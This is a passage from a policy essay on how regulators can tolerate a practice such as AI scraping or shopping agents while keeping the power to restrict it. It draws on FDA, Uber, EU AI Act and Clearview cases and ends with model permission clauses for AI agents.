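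The government did not appeal (Levenson, 2025). The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) formally restored the old wording in September 2025. The FDA still regulates test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories, and the other agency still inspects the laboratories. Another court could disagree with Judge Jordan, but the FDA would first have to issue a new rule. Congress could also expressly give the FDA power over laboratory-developed tests. After 48 years of toleration, the FDA's attempt to regulate these tests produced a ruling against it, so laboratories now have more protection than they did before the FDA acted.

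### Copies of a drug in short supply

In the same spring the FDA succeeded in ending another practice that many patients relied on. Compounding means preparing a medicine to order, for example without an ingredient that a patient is allergic to. Federal law lets licensed pharmacies and larger "outsourcing facilities" compound drugs without FDA approval of each product, but restricts them from making essentially a copy of a drug already on sale. Those restrictions loosen while the drug is on the FDA's shortage list.

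Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro and Zepbound, went on the FDA's drug shortage list in 2022. Compounders began making cheaper versions of both, and telehealth companies prescribed them online. Novo Nordisk estimated in 2025 that about a million Americans were using compounded versions. Those involved could foresee that the permission to compound these drugs would end, but not when.

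The FDA took tirzepatide off its drug shortage list on 2 October 2024. A trade association of outsourcing facilities sued five days later, and the agency agreed to reconsider and not to act against compounders in the meantime. On 19 December it again concluded that the shortage was over, with a fuller explanation. On 21 February 2025 it declared the semaglutide shortage over too.

Each time, the FDA published the dates when it would start enforcing the restrictions, to avoid interrupting patients' treatment. Pharmacies got about 60 days, until 18 February for tirzepatide and 22 April for semaglutide. Outsourcing facilities got about 90 days, until 19 March for tirzepatide and 22 May for semaglutide.

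The compounders argued that the FDA should have gone through a full rulemaking and that many patients still could not get the branded drugs. Judge Mark Pittman of the federal district court for northern Texas refused to suspend the FDA's tirzepatide decision on 5 March and its semaglutide decision on 24 April. Between those two rulings, Judge Jordan, in the neighbouring district, struck down the laboratory rule. The FDA won before Judge Pittman because the statute allowed this compounding only during a shortage, so the agency only had to show that the shortage was over.

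But compounding continued. A pharmacy may still change a drug for an individual patient if the prescriber decides that the change makes a significant difference to that patient. Some companies moved customers to unusual doses or added vitamin B12, and said these were personalised medicines, not copies. In June 2025 Novo Nordisk ended a partnership with the telehealth company Hims & Hers and accused it of using personalisation as a pretext for mass sales. In February 2026 Hims & Hers launched a compounded semaglutide pill but withdrew it within days, after the FDA said it would act against such products.

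The shortage had left behind customers, suppliers and prescribing websites that did not exist in 2021, and the companies used them to expand a narrow exception that had always been in the law. The FDA kept its power to end the temporary permission, but it now has a much larger industry to police under the permanent exception.

### Uber's London licences

Transport for London (TfL) licensed Uber as a private hire operator in May 2012 for five years, the longest period the law allows. This expressly permitted Uber to operate, but TfL at first said nothing about much of how Uber worked. Black cab drivers argued that Uber's app was an illegal taximeter, and TfL asked the High Court to decide. The court ruled in October 2015 that it was not. TfL also considered making passengers wait at least five minutes for a car, but dropped the idea after Uber campaigned against it.

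When the five years ended, TfL gave Uber four more months. On 22 September 2017 it refused to renew the licence because it no longer considered Uber a "fit and proper" operator, the statutory test. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes by drivers, how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and background checks, and its use of software that could hide cars from officials.

Uber said that 3.5 million people in London used its app and 40,000 drivers worked through it. More than 800,000 people signed its petition, and the prime minister, Theresa May, called TfL's refusal disproportionate. TfL did not change its decision. Uber appealed to a magistrates' court and could legally keep operating until the court ruled.

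By the hearing in June 2018, Uber accepted that TfL's decision had been right at the time. The company had changed its management and begun reporting crimes directly to the police. Emma Arbuthnot, the chief magistrate, gave it a licence for only 15 months, with conditions that included independent reports on its conduct every six months, and ordered it to pay TfL's costs of £425,000.

In September 2019 TfL extended Uber's licence by two months, and on 25 November it again refused to renew it. TfL had found that a flaw in Uber's system let unauthorised people upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts, and that they had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed again and kept operating. In September 2020 another magistrate, Tan Ikram, found Uber fit and proper "despite their historical failings" and granted an 18-month licence with 21 conditions. In March 2022 TfL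 itself granted a licence for two and a half years.

TfL obtained changes from Uber that it had been unable to get while the five-year licence was running, even though Uber never had to take its cars off London's streets. TfL also kept the right to review Uber's licence every year or two.

The petition had less effect than Uber's 2015 campaign in New York, where the mayor needed a new law to impose a cap and the city did not pass one until 2018. TfL only had to decide on Uber's licence application. The legal question was whether Uber was fit to hold a licence, and signatures from satisfied passengers were hardly evidence of that. The appeal rules also reduced the pressure on TfL, because no passenger lost the service on the day of the refusal.

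### Why some regulators kept their power

The two FDA disputes are the most useful comparison because the same agency argued both in the same state within a few weeks. In both, patients relied on the practice and the FDA offered a transition. In the drug-copying dispute, a statute made the freedom to copy depend on a shortage. In the laboratory dispute, the FDA claimed an authority that only its own restraint had limited, and nobody had tested whether the claim was sound. A clear statute counted for more than the care the FDA took over reliance, since the agency lost the laboratory case despite making much more generous concessions there.

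The disputes also differ in who had to act when the permission ended. Uber had to apply for a new licence and show that it deserved one. Compounders lost their permission once the FDA found, from supply evidence, that the shortage had ended. The FDA, with its laboratory rule, and the CFPB, with its data rule, each had to write a long regulation and defend it in court while the practice continued. The CFPB is still at this stage, and each change of administration has given opponents another chance to stop the rule.

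It is also harder for a regulator to remove a practice than to change how people carry it out. EU regulators let fintech firms access bank accounts but made them identify themselves, and TfL let Uber stay but made it report crimes. Users kept the service in both cases, so the companies could not easily turn them against the new conditions. Patients paying a few hundred dollars a month for compounded semaglutide, however, stood to lose it, and the branded drugs were often much more expensive, which helps explain why so many moved to altered versions.

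Four chosen cases can show how such mechanisms work, but not how often they occur. These four are well documented because they attracted lawsuits or large public campaigns. A regulator that quietly ended a tolerated practice in six months would have left few traces, as would one that never tried. Two of the four also involve the same agency. The cases therefore don't show that regulators keep their power half the time, or that a dated licence will always protect it. They also differ in several ways. London had an old, clear taxi law as well as a time-limited licence, so it is hard to say how much the expiry date contributed on its own.

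Scraping for AI training is closest to the laboratory tests. No American developer has had to apply for permission, the current tolerance has no approaching end date, and the FTC would have to rely on a general statute. Agents are closer to the budgeting apps. They enter customers' accounts on sites whose owners may be competitors, and the Europeans who dealt with that problem found that they could let customers use such apps without letting the apps pose as the customers.

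## How a regulator can tolerate a practice and keep the power to restrict it

Transport for London kept the power to restrict Uber because Uber's licences expired and it had to apply for new ones. No one needs a licence to crawl the web or launch an AI agent, so a regulator that wants similar control has to create it. Its tools range from a one-paragraph notice to a statute with an expiry date. Each prevents some of the ways a tolerated practice can become an entitlement, but not all of them.

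### Saying that silence is not approval

A regulator's easiest option is to publish a statement that it has not approved a practice by leaving it alone. The US Labor Department could have done this in the dispute over drug representatives. Such a statement also weakens the inference that the agency never thought it had the power to restrict the practice. It should name the practice and the law that may apply to it, and it should come from the agency's leaders, because a court may discount a staff opinion.

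Noncommittal guidance helped the FDA against the e-cigarette makers, but it does not give fair notice, so an agency that has issued nothing else may be unable to punish anyone. The best solution is to take a firm position on one part of the practice and leave the rest undecided. For example, the FTC could announce that it already considers it illegal for a chatbot to reveal a private person's medical history. It could add that it has not decided whether copying public pages for training is unfair, and may yet decide that it is.

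These statements mostly fail through neglect. For example, a staff guide published two years later contradicts them, or the regulator doesn't repeat them for a decade and readers take them for a formality. A disclaimer also doesn't remove the duty to weigh reliance, as the Supreme Court held in *Regents*.

### Permission that can be withdrawn

An authority can also give express written permission and keep the right to withdraw it. The document then defines what companies may expect, which makes it hard for them to claim that a looser practice had become settled. It should state the permitted uses and scale, the conditions, and the grounds for withdrawal. The uses should be specific, because permission for "web crawling" allows far more than permission for "indexing pages for search".

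A sentence reserving the right to revoke a permission is not enough on its own. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that withdraws a licence must usually give written notice of its reasons and a chance to put things right, and the Act defines a licence broadly enough to cover most forms of permission. Officials also dislike revoking permissions, because they have to choose a date and then answer the users who lose a service. An express permission without an end date can therefore easily last as long as unspoken tolerance would have.

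### Letters with an end date

In a no-action letter, an agency's staff tell a company that they will not recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. The letter gives some assurance to that company only, which limits reliance. Two American letters show how much the end date matters.

In 2017, after new EU rules forced European fund managers to pay separately for investment research, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers accept those payments without registering as investment advisers. The relief was set to end in July 2020. The staff extended it once, to July 2023, announced a year ahead that they would not extend it again, and let it lapse.

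The other letter had no end date. In it, the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) agreed in 2014 not to act against PredictIt, a small election-betting market run for a New Zealand university, but reserved the right to end the relief. In August 2022 they withdrew the letter and told PredictIt to close by the following February. Traders sued, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that the withdrawal was probably unlawful because the staff had not properly explained it. In 2025 the CFTC licensed a full exchange for the same business. The SEC's staff did not have to justify a withdrawal, because their letter expired on its own.

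A letter binds only the staff who send it, so a copyright owner or a state attorney general can still sue the company that received it.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms try a product on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened the best-known one in 2016. The cap on customers prevents a firm from gaining an entitlement through political pressure, because a service with 2,000 users cannot flood City Hall with emails. The trial also gives the regulator evidence while a ban would still cause little disruption. The entry rules should fix the number of customers, the length of the trial and what happens to the customers if the regulator refuses permission to continue.

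Sandboxes fail when the practice is already widespread outside them. A sandbox for shopping agents would have made sense in early 2025, but by late 2026 Meta alone had millions of agent accounts, and a firm would have little reason to accept a cap that its competitors ignore. A July 2026 amendment also moved the deadline for EU member states to set up national AI sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

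### Registration and records of data sources

A regulator can use registration to learn who is doing what, and records of data sources let it restrict one part of a practice later. If a developer can show which pages came from health forums, the regulator can order it to leave those pages out of the next training run. If the developer cannot, the only effective order may be to delete the whole model, which courts are likely to resist.

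The EU already requires such records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The summary must name the crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10 per cent of the domains scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers that keep training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. The fine for failing to publish one can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list will probably include newspapers but probably not bloggers, and nobody can tell from a list of domains whether their own name is in the data.

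Records can also weaken the regulator's position, because acquiescence depends on knowledge and an authority that receives a summary every six months can hardly claim later that it did not know about the practice. Another problem is that companies may advertise their registration as a mark of quality. To prevent this, American securities law in the 1930s made it an offence to tell investors that registration means the Commission has approved a security. A register of AI developers should carry the same prohibition.

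### Sunset clauses and the habit of renewal

A sunset clause ends a rule or permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. It reverses the usual default, so those who want a practice to continue have to make the case for it. Law professor Jacob Gersen argued in a 2007 article on temporary legislation that such clauses also let legislators learn from a measure before they commit to it.

An expiry date does not always keep a measure temporary. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, renewed it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban until making it permanent in 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of those permanent in 2006. Britain passed an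 emergency law against terrorism in 1974 with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent Act took over in 2001.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, 36 American states passed sunset laws, which scheduled agencies for abolition unless legislators renewed them. A 1982 count by the campaign group Common Cause found that legislatures had ended roughly a fifth of the about 1,500 agencies they had reviewed and renewed just under half with little or no change. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much time.

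Sunset clauses sometimes work, but it seems to matter who would defend the measure. Congress let its ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, when gun owners were organised against it and its beneficiaries were scattered. Companies that would lose a tax break, however, lobby at every renewal. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law professor, has argued that expiring tax breaks suit both lobbyists and legislators, because each expiry brings the lobbyists back with campaign money. An expiring restriction on scraping would be much more likely to disappear than an expiring permission, because the permission would have organised defenders, while the restriction would mostly protect people who do not know that it exists.

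Drafters can make renewal less automatic by writing a sunset clause that requires a published review some months before the expiry date and forbids renewal in a package with other measures. The clause can also state the rule that applies after expiry, so that nobody can press legislators to renew by warning of a legal vacuum. An agency has to follow this procedure when it renews a permission, but a legislature can vote to ignore it.

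### Announcing the wind-down in advance

A wind-down period gives people time to stop relying on a practice, and it works best if the regulator publishes its length when it first tolerates the practice. Early notice makes a later ban less disruptive and helps the regulator answer claims of unfair surprise or of taking without compensation. The regulator can end new sign-ups on the first day and allow more time for customers who depend on the service.

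A fixed end date would have spared compounders of weight-loss drugs some guesswork, but fixed dates can be postponed. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, nine days before, the EU published an amendment postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, and attributes the delay to the absence of standards that companies needed. Because the delay came from the public side, a regulator that sets a deadline for companies should also set earlier deadlines for itself.

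The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by set deadlines at the latest. Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed start dates instead. That was probably wise, because companies could have lobbied the officials who decided when the rules would start. But the amendment also confirmed a generous exemption. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type and model with no new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

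### Settling the past without licensing the future

A regulator or owner can accept payment for a company's past conduct without permitting it to continue, which blocks the claim that the payment bought a licence. The release should name the works or data it covers, cover conduct only up to a set date, and state that it permits nothing afterwards. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books follows this pattern.

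Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, could not pay a large sum, so it offered the people in its database a share of about 23 per cent in the company. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected the settlement. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to its comparatively "meager" benefits. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, adds that the judges thought the settlement served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment.

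The deal had another fault for anyone who wants to restrict the practice later. The people whose photos Clearview had scraped would have made money only if its business did well, and a settlement should not give the victims of a practice a financial interest in its success.

### Keeping count of who depends on the practice

An agency cannot weigh reliance on a practice well if it starts collecting evidence only when it wants to restrict the practice. It can publish a short annual study of who uses the practice, what they would use instead, and what switching would cost them. The FTC, for instance, could record how many small archives depend on open crawling and how many developers could manage on licensed data. The agency could then use these studies to prepare for a challenge and to see when a restriction is becoming too expensive.

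Companies hold most of the data, so an agency that relies on their figures will get high estimates. Each study also becomes evidence against the agency, because it proves that the agency knew how many people depended on the practice and did nothing. An agency can also keep studying the practice to avoid making a decision.

### Two objections to provisional permission

Provisional rules may deter investment, because a company may not build a data centre on a permission that ends in two years. This is a particular problem for small firms that cannot spread the risk. But provisional rules should be compared with silence from the regulator, which does not offer certainty either. A 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements, by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the British financial sandbox, although the permission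 there was temporary. Some of the gain may come from investors treating admission as an endorsement.

The evidence that permissive rules attract AI investment is thin. Castro (2026), in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, counts 40 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from the EU, and suggests that access to data may be part of the reason. The United States also has more capital and computing power, so the count cannot show how much access to data contributed. If an investment is profitable only if the practice is never restricted, Kaplow's argument about refunds suggests that society may be better off without that investment.

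The more serious objection is that regulators often lack the authority to grant permission. The FTC enforces a prohibition and issues no licences. In 2017 the FDA gave e-cigarette makers until 2022 to apply for approval, and doctors' groups sued. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland held that the agency had exceeded its discretion by in effect suspending the statute, and ordered earlier applications, which led to a 2020 deadline. In Europe a data protection authority cannot waive the General Data Protection Regulation, so a permission that contradicted it would bind nobody.

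An agency in that position can publish its enforcement priorities and explain that the law still applies to everything else. This protects companies less, but it may be all the agency can honestly offer, because only a legislature can add a real permission.

### Extra time for older models in Europe

Legislators and regulators have already used several of these tools on AI, with mixed success. Under *Article 111* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with duties that include the training summary and a policy for respecting owners' reservations of rights. Providers of later models had to comply at once, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

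This is a fairly good wind-down. It has a date, it covers a closed group of models, and few developers will still be selling a 2025 model as their best in August 2027. But the Commission softened it in its July 2025 guidelines. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a provider need not retrain an older model or make it unlearn anything where that is not feasible, if it discloses and justifies what is missing. The Commission also accepts gaps in the training summaries of older models if finding the information would be a disproportionate burden.

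So the Act keeps control over what companies collect from now on but gives up control over most of what older models have already learned. A developer that kept no records in 2022 also faces a lighter burden than one that kept careful records, because it can claim that the information no longer exists.

The guidelines leave another gap when the original provider keeps developing a model. Orrick reports that the Commission always treats the result as the same model, so a company could argue that a version it fine-tuned in 2026 still has until 2027 to comply. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, written before the Act's August 2025 date, covers only the easy cases, in which the original and modified versions both came out before that date or both came out after it.

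The Commission describes its guidelines as not legally binding, which leaves the final interpretation of the AI Act to the EU Court of Justice. But that court held in 2005 that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without reasons compatible with equal treatment and legitimate expectations. Copyright owners can still sue, because the guidelines interpret the AI Act and do not exempt anyone from other laws.

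### Standing objections from data protection authorities

In August 2023, 12 data protection authorities published a joint statement on scraping. By October 2024, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) had 16 signatories, including the authorities of Australia, Britain, Canada and Spain. The signatories declared that personal information on public pages remains subject to privacy law in most countries, and that a platform's contract with a scraper cannot by itself make the scraping lawful. Where a platform may lawfully share data, they recommended a programming interface because the platform can log who uses it and revoke their access.

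The statements work as standing objections, so no company can now say that these authorities had accepted scraping by their silence, or that it had no warning. The authorities excluded search indexing and non-personal data from their objections. However, they addressed the statements mainly to the platforms that host the data, only briefly told scrapers to take note, and set no deadline. The FTC did not sign, so an American company can treat the statements as foreign opinion.

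The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, went further in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. Under the draft, developers should leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt, but a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent from the people whose data is on the page. Under EU copyright rules, by contrast, the same missing file can be enough to let a company copy the page.

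The EDPB also made two concessions. It accepted that a private company may be able to scrape personal data for its own legitimate interests if the scraping is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh those interests, which is a softer line than the Dutch authority's. It also acknowledged that current techniques cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB's candour. Companies will quote the second concession when an authority orders a deletion, and the authority will have to answer that the difficulty is a reason to filter the data beforehand, as the guidelines recommend.

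### Four years of Clearview

Written objections carry more weight if someone enforces the law, and the Clearview case tested whether regulators would. Privacy International and others filed complaints in five jurisdictions in 2021, and regulators in all five found Clearview's conduct illegal. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over its scraping of British residents' pictures. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that British data protection law did not cover its work for foreign police. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

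Clearview then took the matter to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). More than four years had passed since the fine, and no court had decided whether it should stand. The 2025 judgment settled only that the ICO had jurisdiction, and sent the rest back to the lower tribunal (RPC, 2026, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*).

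The ICO has at least objected, so nobody can say that Britain acquiesced. But the delay has given Clearview time to become a larger business with more to lose, and it now argues that an order to delete its data could end the company (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The EU's AI Act instead forbids building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately, and does not ban other scraping. Banning only the worst use is a good way to tolerate the rest without seeming to approve of everything.

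### Britain waits for evidence

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train AI on copyright works unless the owner opted out, and called this its preferred option. It received more than 11,500 responses, and only 3 per cent of respondents backed the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. In March 2026 the government dropped the preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It promised not to introduce reforms until it was confident of their effects, because it considered the evidence on how copyright affects AI development weak. It also chose not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

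This leaves nearly every legal option open. British copyright law still excuses text and data mining only for non-commercial research. A preference in a consultation paper falls far short of the clear promise that English judges look for, so developers who hoped for the exception have little ground for complaint.

The drawback is that, while ministers collect evidence, British businesses are building on foreign models that a British rule on training cannot reach. The government expects most training to take place in the most permissive countries, and British users can use the resulting models. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model trained abroad was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, although the judge gave the claimant, Getty Images, permission to appeal. The government would do better to publish a date by which it will decide, and to measure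 in the meantime how much British businesses depend on foreign models.

### Washington leaves training to the courts

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after the British report, states the administration's belief that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but accepts that others disagree and supports letting the courts decide. It asks Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision. It says Congress may consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively without breaching antitrust law, but should not address when a licence is necessary.

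The courts therefore remain free to rule against a developer, but Congress would wait. Appeals could take years, and in that time developers would gain users and sign contracts while the only body able to set a price, a deadline or a wind-down period did nothing. Companies can also quote the administration's stated belief and the Justice Department's later filing for OpenAI. Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration* notes that the framework does not require developers to disclose their training data, which means many owners will never know they have a claim.

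The framework only makes recommendations, and not everyone in the president's party agrees with it. Alston & Bird note that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from the same week differs on copyright.

### Overriding the states and protecting public data

The framework also asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, but could not regulate AI development. California's rule that developers must describe their training data, which xAI is fighting, would probably be overridden. States also could not unduly burden people's use of AI to do things that are lawful without it. Shopping is lawful without AI, so a company might use that provision to challenge a state law that let shops turn AI agents away.

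Of all these measures, an override gives up the most power to restrict a practice. Once Congress has overruled a state, the state cannot act even if the evidence of harm gets much worse, whereas a state that has merely tolerated the practice can restrict it the next year. The framework also opposes any new federal rulemaking body, so no new regulator would take over the question. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year block on state AI rules, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That block was long, but it at least had an end date. Congress could make an override expire after three years unless it had passed federal rules of its own by then.

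Castro's paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from legal claims over public data if they respected machine-readable opt-outs and used automated tools to filter out sensitive personal information. These conditions are sensible and would improve on what many companies do. But a statutory safe harbour is an entitlement as soon as it becomes law. The proposal also relies on website owners' opt-outs to protect the people described on their pages, who may have had no say in them. A safer version would expire, let an agency tighten the filtering standard, and leave harmful outputs open to challenge, which fits Castro's view that the law should focus on outputs.

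### Model wording for AI agents

The wording below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a statute that forbids companies to offer shopping agents without permission from a regulator, "the Authority". Without such a statute, an operator protected by the Ninth Circuit's ruling would have little reason to accept conditions.

The permission binds the Authority and leaves shops free to refuse agents. Clause 3 makes refusal easier, because shops will be able to recognise agents. The signed requests use a technique Castro describes, in which software attaches a cryptographic signature that the receiving site can check. If a legislature worried that the largest shops would shut out other agents to protect their own, it would have to add a duty to admit them, which carries constitutional risk in the United States. Clause 8 is the most likely to fail, because an operator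 with ten million customers will ask for more time and its customers will support the request.

1. **Permission.** From 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2029, an operator may offer an AI agent that acts on shopping websites for customers who have authorised it. The permission then ends without any further decision by the Authority.
2. **Scope.** The permission covers searching, comparing, filling a basket and buying an item that the customer has approved. It does not cover purchases that the customer has not approved, or the copying of pages to train AI models.
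3. **Identification.** The agent must identify itself and its operator to each website by signed request. It must not pose as a human visitor or as other software.
4. **Data and records.** The agent may take only the data it needs for the customer's task. The operator must register, keep logs for twelve months, and report its number of customers and any security failures every six months.
5. **Other people's rights.** This permission binds only the Authority. It does not oblige a shop to admit an agent, license the use of any work, or limit the rights of any person or the powers of any other public body.
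6. **No approval.** The Authority has not found agents safe or desirable. An operator must not suggest that it has.
7. **Change and withdrawal.** The Authority may change or withdraw this permission on 90 days' notice, with published reasons, after considering milder measures. It may suspend an agent at once to prevent serious harm.
8. **Wind-down.** When the permission ends, operators must stop accepting customers that day. Existing customers may use the agent for 90 more days, or for twelve months if they depend on it because of a disability. Operators must tell customers this when they sign up, and let them take their data with them.
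9. **Reliance.** Operators invest at their own risk, and the Authority will give little weight to money they spend in the hope of renewal. It will give more weight to customers and small businesses that could not protect themselves. Each year it will publish a study of who depends on agents, what else they could use, and what a change would cost them.
10. **Renewal.** The Authority may renew this permission only by a new decision, which it must publish with reasons and an up-to-date study by 31 August 2028. It may renew the permission once. Any longer extension needs a vote of the legislature.
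11. **Past conduct.** This permission does not excuse anything that an operator did before 1 March 2027.
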